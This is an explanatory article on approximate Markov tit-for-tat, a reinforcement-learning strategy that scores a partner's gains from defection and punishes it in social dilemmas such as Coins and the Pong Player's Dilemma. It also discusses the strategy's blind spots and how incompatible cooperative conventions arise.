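# How approximate Markov tit-for-tat detects defection

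## Reciprocity when cooperation is not a single move

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) is a strategy for two-player games in which each player can gain by exploiting the other, but both end up worse off if both do so. An agent using it starts by cooperating, keeps a running estimate of how much its partner has gained by cheating, and stops cooperating for a while once the estimate grows too large. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) designed the strategy at Facebook AI Research and described it in *Maintaining Cooperation in Complex Social Dilemmas Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built it for agents that use reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The strategy is named after tit-for-tat, a much older and simpler rule. Most of the difficulty in amTFT comes from applying that rule to games where a single move is neither cooperative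 nor uncooperative on its own.

### Tit-for-tat and Grim trigger

The older rule, tit-for-tat, is a strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. In the version the political scientist Robert Axelrod describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two players who both reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

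Repeating the game can give players a reason to cooperate, but not if both know which round is the last. In that case, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first round. If the end is uncertain and the players care enough about later rounds, one player can make defection unprofitable for the other by basing its future moves on what the other has done.

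Tit-for-tat is about the simplest way to do so. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980, the first with 14 entries and the second with 63. Axelrod credited its success to four properties: it avoids needless conflict by cooperating as long as the other player does, responds to an uncalled-for defection, forgives after responding, and behaves clearly enough for the other player to recognise and adapt to it. He had expected that being slow to anger would work better, but found the reverse, because a player whose defection goes unanswered may conclude that defecting works. He argued that stable cooperation requires a player to detect violations before they accumulate beyond what retaliation can outweigh.

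Grim trigger is similar to tit-for-tat but unforgiving. It cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. This severe threat is a strong deterrent, but a single accidental defection, or a cooperative move mistaken for one, ends cooperation permanently.

Axelrod's tournaments are weaker evidence for tit-for-tat than its fame suggests. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving Fortran code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs, but the original field was especially favourable to it. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, took the scores from the first tournament, split its 15 programs (the 14 entries and a random player) into three groups in every possible way, and sent each group's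 winner to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these two-stage contests, well behind two other programs. These results do little to weaken the case for amTFT, because Lerer and Peysakhovich were interested in tit-for-tat's properties rather than its tournament success. They wanted an agent that cooperates with cooperators, returns to cooperation after a breakdown, and behaves in a way that partners can understand and defectors cannot keep exploiting.

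### Where copying the last move breaks down

Copying the other player's last move requires knowing whether that move was cooperation or defection, and in most interactions moves are not labelled this way. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) write in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, "Cooperativeness is a property that applies to policies, not elementary actions". A policy is a player's whole rule of behaviour. In Gathering, one of their games, two players collect apples, and each can fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a time after two hits. One shot does not make a player a defector, so the researchers measured how often a policy fired. Their general definition sets two cut-offs on a measure of this kind. Policies below the lower cut-off count as cooperative and those above the higher one as defecting, while some may fall in between, in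 neither class.

In a game like this, a more sensible version of tit-for-tat than literal copying would have the judge (the agent assessing its partner) work out what a cooperative partner would have done and treat any other action as a defection. Copying makes no sense because if a partner steps left to grab something that was yours, stepping left in reply accomplishes nothing.

Lerer and Peysakhovich explain why this fails too. A player heading for a square below and to the left of its own can go left and then down, or down and then left. Both routes take two steps and may give every player the same payoff. A detector set to expect one order will register a defection if the player takes the other. Noise in carrying out moves and errors in the detector's learned model of cooperation produce more mismatches. Combined with Grim trigger, such a detector can end cooperation with a partner who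 did not intend to defect.

Earlier methods for repeated games punish a deviation in the next repetition of the game. Lerer and Peysakhovich consider agents that play only once, so any punishment has to happen within the same game.

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat compares the values of actions instead of the actions themselves. An agent using it estimates how much better off its partner is than if the partner had taken the cooperative action. At least if these estimates are accurate, the partner isn't penalized for choosing one of two equivalent routes over the other.

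### Markov games and what a move is worth

A *Markov game* has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule and a reward rule. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a board. At each step both players act. The transition rule then gives the probability of each next state, and the reward rule gives each player's payoff for that step. "Markov" means that both rules depend only on the current state and actions, not on how play arrived there. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is the special case with one state.

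A *policy*, written π, assigns a probability to each available action in each state. *Discounting* gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by δ^t. Lerer and Peysakhovich used a discount factor of 0.98 to train agents for one of their games. At that rate, a point 34 steps away counts for about half a point now (this calculation is not in their paper).

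The *value function* V gives the total discounted reward that a player can expect from a given state onwards, if both players follow stated policies. It always refers to a pair of policies, because a position that is worth a lot beside a cooperative partner may be worth little beside a thief. The *Q-function* gives the same expectation with one change: the player takes a particular action now, and the policies take over from the next step. In symbols, leaving out the reference to the policies,

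Q(s, a) = expected reward now from taking a in state s + δ × expected V(next state).

The *advantage* of an action is the difference Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much a player gains or loses by taking that action once instead of following its policy. For example, if a player's policy is worth 10 points from the current state, and stepping the wrong way once before resuming the policy is worth 9.8, the wrong step has an advantage of −0.2. The debit, the central quantity in amTFT, is similar. It measures how much the partner gains by taking its actual action instead of the cooperative one, assuming both players cooperate afterwards.

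Lerer and Peysakhovich call a pair of policies cooperative if it maximises the sum of the two players' values. A pair is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing its own policy alone. They define a *social dilemma* as a game in which no cooperative pair is an equilibrium. If one player commits to cooperating in every state, the other can earn more at the first player's expense.

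Leibo and colleagues define social dilemmas more broadly than Lerer and Peysakhovich. They take a cooperative and a defecting policy, compute the long-run payoffs for each combination, and put them in a two-by-two table like the Prisoner's Dilemma's. R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, T from defecting against a cooperator, and S from cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear). Because fear alone is enough, this definition includes the Stag Hunt, where players defect only out of fear that the other will. Defecting against a cooperator in a Stag Hunt brings no gain, so mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the game is not a dilemma in Lerer and Peysakhovich's sense. Their narrower definition suits amTFT, which detects defection by measuring how much a player gains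 from it.

### Coins and the Pong Player's Dilemma

Lerer and Peysakhovich tried amTFT on two games. In *Coins*, two players, each with their own colour, move up, down, left or right on a 5 by 5 board. Coins of either colour appear at random places, with probability 0.1 per time step. A player collects a coin by moving onto it and gains 1 point, whatever its colour. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The game has a small chance of ending at every step, and lasts 500 steps on average.

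A player who takes its own coin adds 1 to the combined score, and a player who takes the other's coin subtracts 1 from it, because the taker gains 1 and the other player loses 2. The players do best together if each leaves the other's coins alone, but each is tempted to take them because a coin earns the taker one point whatever its colour. If both players take every coin they can reach, about half the coins go to the wrong player and the combined score should average near zero. This is roughly what happened when Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of agents to maximize only their own points.

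The *Pong Player's Dilemma* is the Atari game Pong with different scoring. Pong is a simplified table tennis with one paddle on each side of the screen. A player who scores earns 1 point and the other player loses 2. Every goal therefore lowers the combined total by 1, and the best joint result is for nobody to score. However, a player who never tries to score can be exploited by one who does. The agents see only the pixels on the screen. Cheating is spread over more steps than in Coins, where the theft itself happens on one identifiable step. A goal in Pong results from a series of small paddle movements, none of which needs to look hostile.

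### Why the judge needs a memory

Suppose that in Coins the partner walks onto a coin of the judge's colour. The coin disappears, and the board looks the same as it would if the coin had been the partner's own colour. The state contains the positions of the players and any remaining coins, but no record of who took which coin.

A policy as defined above takes only the current state as input, so it must respond to a defector and a cooperator in the same way whenever the state is the same. Lerer and Peysakhovich say that players without memory therefore cannot maintain cooperation in either game. In some games the current state does contain evidence of past behavior, but in these two it does not, and a general method cannot rely on such evidence.

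An agent could learn what to remember, for instance with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. But it might not learn to use that memory to support cooperation. Constant defection by both players is an equilibrium even when both have perfect memories, and agents that train against copies of themselves may settle into it. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that even in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a memory of one round, constant defection can attract learners more strongly than the strategies that sustain cooperation. They therefore designed the memory by hand to hold two numbers, a running total W of the partner's gains and a count of the punishment turns remaining.

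### One pass through the loop

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) grew out of an idealised strategy that Lerer and Peysakhovich call oracle Markov tit-for-tat. An agent using the oracle version knows the exact value of every action and has unlimited computing power. Whenever its partner departs from the cooperative policy, it adds enough turns of punishment to cancel what the partner gained. Real agents have only estimates, hence the word "approximate". If an agent punished every apparent gain, its own estimation errors would keep setting off punishments, so amTFT lets gains accumulate up to a threshold T before it reacts. Tolerating error in this way is in tension with Axelrod's advice to respond quickly, because a partner goes unpunished as long as its total gain stays below T.

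The judge does all its training before the game, against a copy of itself. It learns a cooperative policy, π^C, from the combined rewards of both players, and a selfish policy, π^D, from each player's own reward. It then plays a single game, without a trial run, against a partner whose policy it does not know.

The judge starts with π^C. After each of the partner's actions, it estimates how much reward the partner can now expect and how much it could have expected if it had taken the cooperative action. The debit D for that step is the first estimate minus the second. D should be positive if the partner has just taken one of the judge's coins, and close to zero if it has only chosen another equally good route to its own coin. The judge adds D to W and compares the result with T.

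If W has not passed T, the amTFT judge keeps playing π^C. If it has, the judge calculates the number of turns k it must play π^D for the partner to lose more than it gained, by a factor α set in advance. It then resets W to zero and plays π^D for k turns, during which the partner's actions do not add to W. After that, it returns to π^C and resumes counting from zero, whatever the partner did during those turns, whereas tit-for-tat would wait for the partner to cooperate first.

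## Scoring one action by what the partner gains

In symbols, the debit for one of the partner's actions is

D = Q_CC(s, a) − Q_CC(s, a^C)

Here s is the state before the partner moved, a is the action the partner took, and a^C is the action the cooperative policy, π^C, would have chosen for it. Q_CC(s, a), the cooperative reference, is the partner's own expected total discounted reward if it takes action a in state s and both players follow π^C from then on. CC stands for cooperation on both sides.

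Both terms start from the same state and assume the same cooperative future, so they differ only in the effect of this one action. Any advantage the partner had before it moved raises both terms and cancels out. The partner's reputation doesn't matter either, because the judge uses the same Q_CC for a partner that usually defects as for one that always cooperates.

If π^C always picks the same action a^C in a given state, taking that action and then following π^C is the same as following π^C throughout. Q_CC(s, a^C) then equals the partner's value V(s), and the debit equals the advantage of the partner's action under mutual cooperation.

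### Whose reward Q_CC has to predict

It is easy to put the wrong Q-function into this formula. The judge learns π^C from the sum of both players' rewards, and that training often also produces an estimate of the summed value. Reusing that estimate here would save effort, but the detector would no longer work.

To see why, suppose that π^C maximises the summed reward, and let Q_sum be the summed value of an action when both players cooperate afterwards. If some action a had a higher Q_sum than a^C, the players could raise their total by having the partner take a in this state and then returning to π^C. No such action exists, because π^C already gives the highest total they can reach. Every deviation therefore scores zero or less, and the running total never rises above a positive threshold. A learned π^C is never quite optimal, so a few deviations might still score above zero. In those cases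 the partner would have found a better joint move than π^C, and the judge would count the improvement towards defection.

Q_CC therefore has to predict the partner's own reward, although the policies it assumes come from training on the sum. In the first version of their paper, Lerer and Peysakhovich train the Q-function on the original rewards, which avoids the problem. The later version is harder to follow because its formal definition of Q uses a player's own reward, but the learned Q_CC appears directly after the summed reward R1 + R2. A reader could easily take Q_CC for the value of the sum. Their description of rollouts (simulated continuations of the game) supports the own-reward reading, because there they compare the partner's average total reward, where "total" means summed over time, not over both players.

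Scoring a partner by its own reward requires knowing that reward. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) build a family of agents on amTFT and point out that these agents need full knowledge of the other player's rewards during both training and play. This requirement is easy to meet in Coins, where the scoring rule is the same for everyone and never changes. It is a much stronger assumption for two companies' negotiating systems, one of the uses Stastny and colleagues have in mind.

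Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the assumption in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, which describes a recent descendant of amTFT. The agent estimates the other player's interests from its own Q-function. It predicts how the other player will respond to a candidate action, then evaluates the exchange with the roles swapped, as if it had made the other player's move and the other player had made the agent's. It multiplies the result by a chosen weight and adds it to its ordinary Q-value. The players' payoffs can differ, but their available actions and game logic must be the same. Morri and colleagues describe the augmented value as a crude approximation of the two players' combined reward. A judge could not use it in place of Q_CC, for the reason above. A detector that tracks joint welfare treats actions that lower the value as suspicious.

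### One stolen coin

Suppose the board in Coins holds a single coin of the judge's colour. The judge is about to take it, but the partner takes it first. The following arithmetic is a simplification that does not come from Lerer and Peysakhovich, and it ignores discounting and any effect on later coins.

| | If the partner leaves the coin | If the partner takes it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's reward | 0 | +1 | +1 |
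| Judge's reward | +1 | −2 | −3 |
| Joint total | +1 | −1 | −2 |

The judge loses 3 points because it receives the 2-point penalty and misses the coin it would have collected. An amTFT judge records a debit of about 1, the partner's gain, rather than its own loss. A detector built on the judge's own loss would record 3, and one built on lost joint welfare would record 2. A judge that mistakenly used the summed Q-function in the debit formula would record −2, so each theft would move the running total further from the threshold.

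Discounting changes these figures slightly. If the judge were four steps from its coin and the discount factor were 0.98, that coin would be worth about 0.92 to it, and its loss would be about 2.92. The theft also clears the board early, so the next coin appears sooner, which helps both players a little.

The judge counts only what the partner gained, ignoring two thirds of the damage, because the score is meant to make cheating unprofitable. If the partner gains 1 point by stealing a coin, a punishment that takes away more than 1 point removes the profit, whether the coin's owner lost 3 points or 300. However, the debit is a poor measure of how badly the game is going for the judge.

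In theory, the judge loses at least as much as the debit. A deviation changes the joint total by the partner's gain plus the change in the judge's own expected reward. If π^C is optimal, a deviation cannot raise that total, so the judge must lose at least as much as the partner gains. This is an inference from Lerer and Peysakhovich's definitions, and it holds only for exact values and an exactly optimal π^C. Under those conditions, a positive debit always means that the partner has gained at the judge's expense, though an action can also hurt the judge without producing a positive debit.

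### Two routes to the same coin

Lerer and Peysakhovich note that policies that lead to the same outcomes have an expected debit of zero, even if their actions differ. We can apply the formula to the earlier case of two equally short routes.

Suppose a coin of the partner's colour is diagonally adjacent to the partner, one square left and one square down. π^C would go left first, but the partner goes down. Either way, it reaches the coin on its second step. With a discount factor of 0.98, both opening moves are worth 0.98 plus whatever comes later, so the debit is zero. For the next step, the judge evaluates the partner from its new square. A cooperative partner there would go left onto the coin. The actual partner does so, and the debit is zero again.

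Matching actions would have produced one false defection here, or two if the judge had held the partner to the whole planned route.

In Coins, the two routes have almost the same value. A new coin appears only when the board is empty, so neither route gives the partner a better chance of reaching another coin. In a game where new objects keep appearing along the way, two equally long routes could differ slightly in value. The partner would then receive a small debit or credit, which is still more accurate than calling the unexpected route a defection.

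### When the debit appears

Suppose that the partner is three squares from a coin of the judge's colour and starts walking towards it. After one step the debit is still close to zero, even though a human observer may already see what the partner intends, because Q_CC assumes that the partner will cooperate from the next step onwards. On that assumption the partner will turn away and leave the coin alone, so the step only changes its position. If the step puts the partner one move further from its own next coin, it loses about 0.02 points at a discount factor of 0.98, and if the step leaves it better placed, the debit is slightly positive.

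At the third step, the partner takes the coin. It keeps that point however well it behaves afterwards, so the debit jumps to about 1.

The judge therefore counts only the theft against the partner, not the approach. If the partner wanders towards the wrong coin and then turns back, nothing is counted against it, which seems right. But the judge also gets no early warning, so it cannot start punishing until the partner has taken the coin. It could get a warning by assuming that the partner would carry on selfishly, because each step towards the coin would then raise the partner's expected reward. But an honest partner passing the coin on its way elsewhere would then also look like a thief.

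In the Pong Player's Dilemma, the profitable action comes some time before the reward. Suppose the partner hits a shot that the judge has a 30% chance of missing, while a cooperative return would carry no such risk. Leaving out discounting, the shot is worth about 0.3 points more to the partner than the cooperative return, so with an accurate Q_CC the debit for the shot is about 0.3. That is the right score whether or not the judge reaches the ball. If the judge misses, the goal adds nothing to the debit, because the partner's paddle movements no longer affect the result by then.

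A simpler version of the debit loses this ability. Stastny and colleagues use a variant of amTFT without rollouts, in which the debit is the difference in immediate reward between the partner's actual action and a simulated cooperative one. For the stolen coin this gives 1, the same as Q_CC, and the steps leading up to the theft give exactly zero. Their environments were coin games and repeated games with a payoff table for each round, where an action is rewarded immediately. The method would fail in Pong, where the point comes some time after the shot that wins it. When the partner hits the shot, neither the actual nor the simulated action brings a reward yet, and when the goal goes in, the partner gets its point whatever its paddle does on that step. The difference is zero both times, so the partner could score repeatedly without adding to its debit.

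### Clumsy partners and spiteful ones

A partner can also do worse for itself than a cooperator would. Suppose it stands beside its own coin and steps away instead of taking it. It needs one move to come back and another to collect the coin, so it gets the coin two steps late. At a discount factor of 0.98, the coin is worth about 0.96 instead of 1, which gives a debit of −0.04, or a little lower because its later coins are also late.

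The judge suffers from this too, since no new coin can appear until the partner clears the board. But the partner has gained nothing, so the judge does not count the blunder as defection. This is sensible because a partner that loses by its own mistakes already has a reason to stop making them. Punishment would do little except risk ending cooperation with a partner that was trying to cooperate.

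The same blunder produces a much larger debit under the immediate-reward shortcut. The cooperative action would have earned the partner 1 point on that step and the actual action earned 0, so the debit is −1. If the judge carried negative debits forward, one step of hesitating next to a coin would offset a theft.

Spite is a more serious gap. A partner can leave its own coin on the board and never collect it. Under the cooperative policy, the judge leaves the partner's coins alone, and no other coin can appear while this one remains, so both players stop receiving rewards. At every step, Q_CC is calculated as if the partner will collect the coin shortly, so each refusal is scored as a brief delay, with a small negative debit. The judge could lose all of its future reward because of this partner and never record a positive debit.

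The spiteful partner in this example loses reward by harming the judge, but a partner can also do harm without losing any. Suppose Coins were changed so that a player who took the other's coin gained nothing, while the owner still lost 2 points. Taking the judge's coin would then leave the partner's reward unchanged and the judge 3 points worse off. The debit would be about zero, the same as when the partner chooses another route to its own coin, because the debit measures outcome equivalence only by what happens to the partner.

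A defender of amTFT could reply that a self-interested partner has no motive to cause harm if it gains nothing by doing so. This is a good reply if the partner cares only about its own score in the game.

Some agents have other aims, though. Morri and colleagues train a second, adversarial policy for their agent by subtracting the estimated value to the other player instead of adding it, again with a chosen weight. If the weight is 1 and the estimates are right, the agent will accept any loss smaller than the one it causes the other player. Such an agent could do a lot of damage to an amTFT judge, which would record only the part that happened to benefit the agent. The judge has only the game's rewards to work from. If it also knew the partner's real objective, it could correct for this by computing Q_CC from that objective, because harming the judge would then count as a gain.

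### When π^C has no single cooperative action

The formula refers to a single cooperative action, a^C, but a learned policy may not always choose the same action. In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents choose their moves with a softmax, which converts a network's scores into probabilities, so every move has some chance of being chosen and the agents occasionally make a bad one.

This matters mainly because the likely actions can be worth different amounts to the partner. π^C is trained on the players' total, regardless of how they share it. As an invented example, suppose that in some state, going left gives the partner an expected 9.9 points and the judge 8.1, while going down gives the partner 10 and the judge 8. Both moves give a total of 18. Suppose also that π^C goes left 60% of the time and down 40%, and that the partner follows it exactly.

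If the judge uses the most likely action, left, as its standard, the partner's debit is 0 when it goes left and 0.1 when it goes down. The debit averages 0.04 each time the partner meets this state, even though the partner is following π^C exactly. If the more likely action had been the one that favoured the partner, the judge would have been slightly too lenient instead.

The judge could instead draw an action at random from π^C and use that as the standard. For a partner that follows π^C, the draw will sometimes be worth 0.1 more than the partner's action and sometimes 0.1 less, and these differences cancel on average. But the random draw adds noise to the score. If π^C steals a coin 2% of the time, the standard will also be a theft in 2% of draws. In those cases, a partner that steals scores zero and an honest partner scores about −1.

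The judge avoids most of this by averaging the action values, weighted by their probabilities under π^C, which here gives 0.6 × 9.9 + 0.4 × 10 = 9.94. This average is the partner's value V(s), so the debit is again the advantage. Going left scores −0.04 and going down scores 0.06. A cooperative partner's average score is exactly zero, and the variance is half of what it is with a random draw. The switching rule in Morri and colleagues also averages over the cooperative policy's action probabilities, but it averages the agent's own augmented values rather than the partner's rewards.

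Even with averaging, a partner can gain by being selective. If it always goes down, it scores 0.06 each time, and the judge loses the same amount relative to its own average. Yet π^C goes down 40% of the time, and doing so does not lower the joint total.

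## Where the cooperative standard comes from

An amTFT judge scores each action against π^C, the cooperative policy it learned before the game without its partner. A partner that learned to cooperate in a different way can therefore build up a debit while trying to cooperate. How often this happens depends on which policy the judge's training produces and how similar the policies from two separate training runs are.

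### Two training runs

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained both of the judge's policies by self-play, in which a learning agent plays against a copy of itself. For Coins, they used a neural network with two main outputs. One gives the probability of each of the four moves, and the other predicts the discounted reward from the current state onwards. After each batch of 32 games, the learning algorithm compares the rewards that followed each move with the network's predictions. It then raises the probability of moves that turned out better than predicted, lowers the probability of the others, and corrects the predictions. Training lasted 40,000 games. For the Pong Player's Dilemma, they used a related method that plays many games in parallel, for a total of 38,000 games.

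The judge needs two such runs, one for π^D and one for π^C. They differ only in the reward. In the selfish run each copy receives its own points, and in the cooperative run each copy receives the sum of both players' points, R1 + R2. Under the rules of Coins, this gives a learner the following rewards:

| Event | Selfish run | Cooperative run |
|---|---|---|
| The learner takes its own coin | +1 | +1 |
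| The learner takes the other's coin | +1 | −1 |
| The other takes its own coin | 0 | +1 |
| The other takes the learner's coin | −2 | −1 |

A selfish learner learns to take every coin, while a cooperative one learns to leave the other player's coins alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that selfish pairs and cooperative pairs collected almost the same number of coins per game, so the large difference in their combined scores came from who took which coin.

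### One controller with two bodies

Standard guarantees that reinforcement learning will converge apply to a single agent in an environment whose rules stay the same while it learns. The cooperative run fits this description because both players receive the same reward. Lerer and Peysakhovich think of the two players as one "super-agent" that controls both and maximises that reward. Its action at each step is a pair of moves (one of 16 pairs in Coins), and no other agent is learning.

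Selfish training may not converge, because each learner treats the other as part of its environment, and that environment changes as the other learns. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner that shifts towards paper because its opponent favours rock gives the opponent a reason to shift towards scissors, and the two may keep adapting to each other indefinitely. Lerer and Peysakhovich say that convergence is hard to prove in general. Standard methods worked in their experiments, but more complex games may need other training procedures. If selfish training does converge, each policy is a best response to the other, so the pair is approximately a Nash equilibrium.

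The punishment policy π^D has no memory, which helps keep it selfish. The same restriction stops ordinary learners from sustaining cooperation. If the learners had memory, knowing that they had reached an equilibrium would not narrow down their payoffs much because, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out, almost any payoffs that are individually rational for both players are equilibrium payoffs in a repeated game.

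The comparison with a single controller has limits. In practice each copy chooses its own move, so two copies could settle on a joint policy that neither can improve alone, although they could improve it by changing together. More importantly, a single-agent problem has one optimal value for each state but may have many optimal policies. A single controller picks one of these policies and moves both bodies accordingly. But if two designers each train a controller and each controls one body, the two bodies may follow different optimal policies.

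### When cooperators are exchangeable

Lerer and Peysakhovich rule this problem out by assumption. In one version of their paper, they assume that the game has only one cooperative pair of policies. They leave games with several such pairs to future work, and mention communication within each time step as a possible solution. In another version, they make the weaker assumption that cooperative policies are exchangeable.

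Suppose that (π1, π2) and (ρ1, ρ2) are both cooperative pairs, where the number shows which player uses the policy. Exchangeability requires that the mixed pairs (π1, ρ2) and (ρ1, π2) be cooperative too, and that each player expect the same reward in all four pairs.

A game can meet the first requirement and fail the second. In the earlier example of a partner choosing between left and down, any mixture of cooperators reaches the same total. But a judge that learned to expect left still records a debit when its partner chooses down.

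Coins should meet both requirements, as long as the players cannot block each other. Each cooperator takes a shortest route to its own coins and leaves the other player's alone, and its route does not affect how quickly the other collects. The tournament results fit this. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 20 copies of their agents and drew each match's players at random from them, so judge and partner usually came from different training runs. Pairs of amTFT agents still earned almost as much as pairs that always cooperated, although Grim trigger, which uses the same detector, did much worse against itself.

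### Two boats and one bay

A small change of setting is enough to make exchangeability fail. In this invented example, two fishers each choose daily between a bay and the open sea. A fisher alone in the bay catches 3 fish, and two in the bay catch 1.5 each. A fisher at sea always catches 1. Each can also rob the other's nets, in which case the robber gains 1 and the other loses 2, like a theft in Coins. Every day starts from the same state.

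The highest total is 4, with one boat in the bay, the other at sea and no robbery. Either boat can have the bay, so two arrangements reach this total. Policies without memory cannot take turns, because their input is the same every day, and choosing at random would lower the total. A selfish boat does best by fishing in the bay and robbing the other, whatever the other does. Two selfish boats therefore get 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5 each. Both boats do better under either cooperative arrangement.

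Suppose that two designers both train for the highest total. The first designer's run settles on boat 1 having the bay, and the second designer's run settles on boat 2 having it. Both boats go to the bay and each catch 1.5. Boat 1 expected boat 2 to go to sea and catch 1, so it records a debit of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Boat 2 records the same debit against boat 1, even though both boats are doing what their own training identified as cooperation.

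Lerer and Peysakhovich used a threshold of 1 in their tournament. Both running totals pass that threshold on the third day, when they reach 1.5, and both boats then start robbing nets. With their punishment multiplier of 4, each boat's punishment must make its partner lose more than 6 fish. Each judge estimates that the partner loses 0.5 fish a day, so the punishment lasts 13 days (ignoring discounting). Then both boats stop robbing, stay in the bay, and start the cycle again. Each boat averages about 0.69 fish a day over the 16 days, but it could have had 1 a day by leaving the bay to the other.

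The opposite mismatch produces no punishment. If each boat has learned to leave the bay to the other, both go to sea and catch 1 each, half the possible total. Each judge compares its partner's catch with an expected catch of 3, so it records a debit of −2. Because amTFT reacts only to mismatches from which the partner gains, the boats can keep losing this catch for the whole game.

For the same reason, an amTFT agent with accurate values would never record a positive debit in a game where both players always receive the same reward, because any departure from an optimal π^C lowers that shared reward or leaves it unchanged. If two drivers learn to keep to different sides of the road and collide, both lose, and neither would count the other as a defector.

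### Same objective, different conventions

The philosopher David Lewis described a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with more than one solution. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) applies his idea to artificial agents, which acquire such regularities in self-play. In *cross-play*, researchers pair agents from independent training runs and compare their scores with those in self-play to test whether the agents' conventions are compatible.

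Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce incompatible conventions even if they differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the algorithm's random choices. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) gives this as the reason for studying how agents can cooperate with new partners without further training. Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints, is a well-known case. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Hanabi policies that score well together fail with separately trained partners.

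Other tasks show almost no such effect. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) compared driving agents from five independent training runs and found that they did about as well in cross-play as in self-play, in both success rate and realism. This is plausibly because roads and lanes already determine much of who goes where. Coin colours play a similar role in Coins, but nothing in the boats' surroundings determines which of them should have the bay.

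Some recent methods try to supply what the boats lack. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) train agents to align their visual attention on prominent objects that an unfamiliar partner can also see, and report better coordination with unknown partners. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), language models write the players' policies as short programs in separate runs that don't communicate. A critic checks each player's program separately against a shared specification, which has to be precise enough for independent critics to approve compatible programs. A one-line specification would be enough for the boats, but it would also decide which boat catches 3 fish and which catches 1.

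An agent could instead work out its partner's convention during play. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) start with a population of trained policies and group them into conventions by how well each pair scores together. They then train partners that can each adapt to only some of these conventions. An agent trained with these partners has to test what each one can do and steer it towards the best convention they share. Sriraman and colleagues report that their agents outperform earlier methods when partners can follow several conventions.

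This would be hard to carry over to amTFT. Their tasks give all players the same reward, so a partner has no reason to hide what it can do, whereas a boat that wants the bay has a reason to appear unable to go anywhere else. Probing is also risky with an amTFT partner, because a boat that enters the bay to see whether the other will leave gains 0.5 and adds that amount to its debit. One of their two methods for finding conventions also assumes that any two agents with the same convention are compatible. Sriraman and colleagues note that this can fail when players must take different roles and nothing in the environment assigns them, as is the case for the boats.

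Cross-play evidence from games with conflicting interests is scarcer, and some of it shows real defection. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on all 12 ordered pairings of a group of language models in four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every pairing of the small 8-billion-parameter model with a larger one collapsed into mutual defection, although the larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves. The small model was playing selfishly, so an amTFT judge would have been right to punish it. In Battle of the Sexes, where players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one, pairings with the small model failed to take turns. The study links this to the model's difficulty with randomising, which punishment would probably not fix.

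### Total welfare or equality

So far both designers have wanted the highest total. Stastny and colleagues study *normative disagreement*, their term for designers wanting different things. Their simplest example is Bach or Stravinsky, an unequal version of Battle of the Sexes. If both players choose Bach, the first gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

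Three reasonable objectives give three different answers here. Maximising the total favours Bach, with 5 points against 4. Maximising the reward of the worse-off player favours Stravinsky, with 2 against 1. Maximising the product of the two rewards, a criterion named after John Nash, favours a coin toss that both players can see. The toss gives expected rewards of 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5, while either fixed choice gives 4. Stastny and colleagues would still call some preferences unreasonable, such as preferring payoffs of (1, 11) to (15, 10), because no impartial objective favours (1, 11).

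To test the effect of such disagreements, they let the cooperative run maximise any chosen objective instead of the sum. They used two objectives in their amTFT experiments. One was the total, and the other was an inequity-averse objective,

V1 + V2 − β × expected |e1 − e2|

where e1 and e2 are running totals of each player's rewards that give less weight to older ones, and β sets how heavily inequality counts. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in Coins, which have one obvious form of cooperation, independently trained agents typically cooperated. In two games with several competing forms, scores fell slightly between agents with the same objective and steeply between agents with different ones. In these experiments, then, different objectives did much more damage than different conventions.

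One of the two games was repeated Bach or Stravinsky. The other was a variant of Coins with two coins on the board at a time. Both players must step onto the "Cooperation coin" together to collect it, and it benefits one player more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the "Disagreement coin". The players' total reward is highest if they always go for the Cooperation coin. An inequity-averse policy occasionally lets the less favoured player take a Disagreement coin as compensation.

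The table gives the cross-play scores in this variant. A score of 1 means the best possible result under at least one of the two objectives, and 0 means cooperation failed. The rows and columns stand for the two roles, which are not interchangeable.

| | Total | Inequity-averse | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

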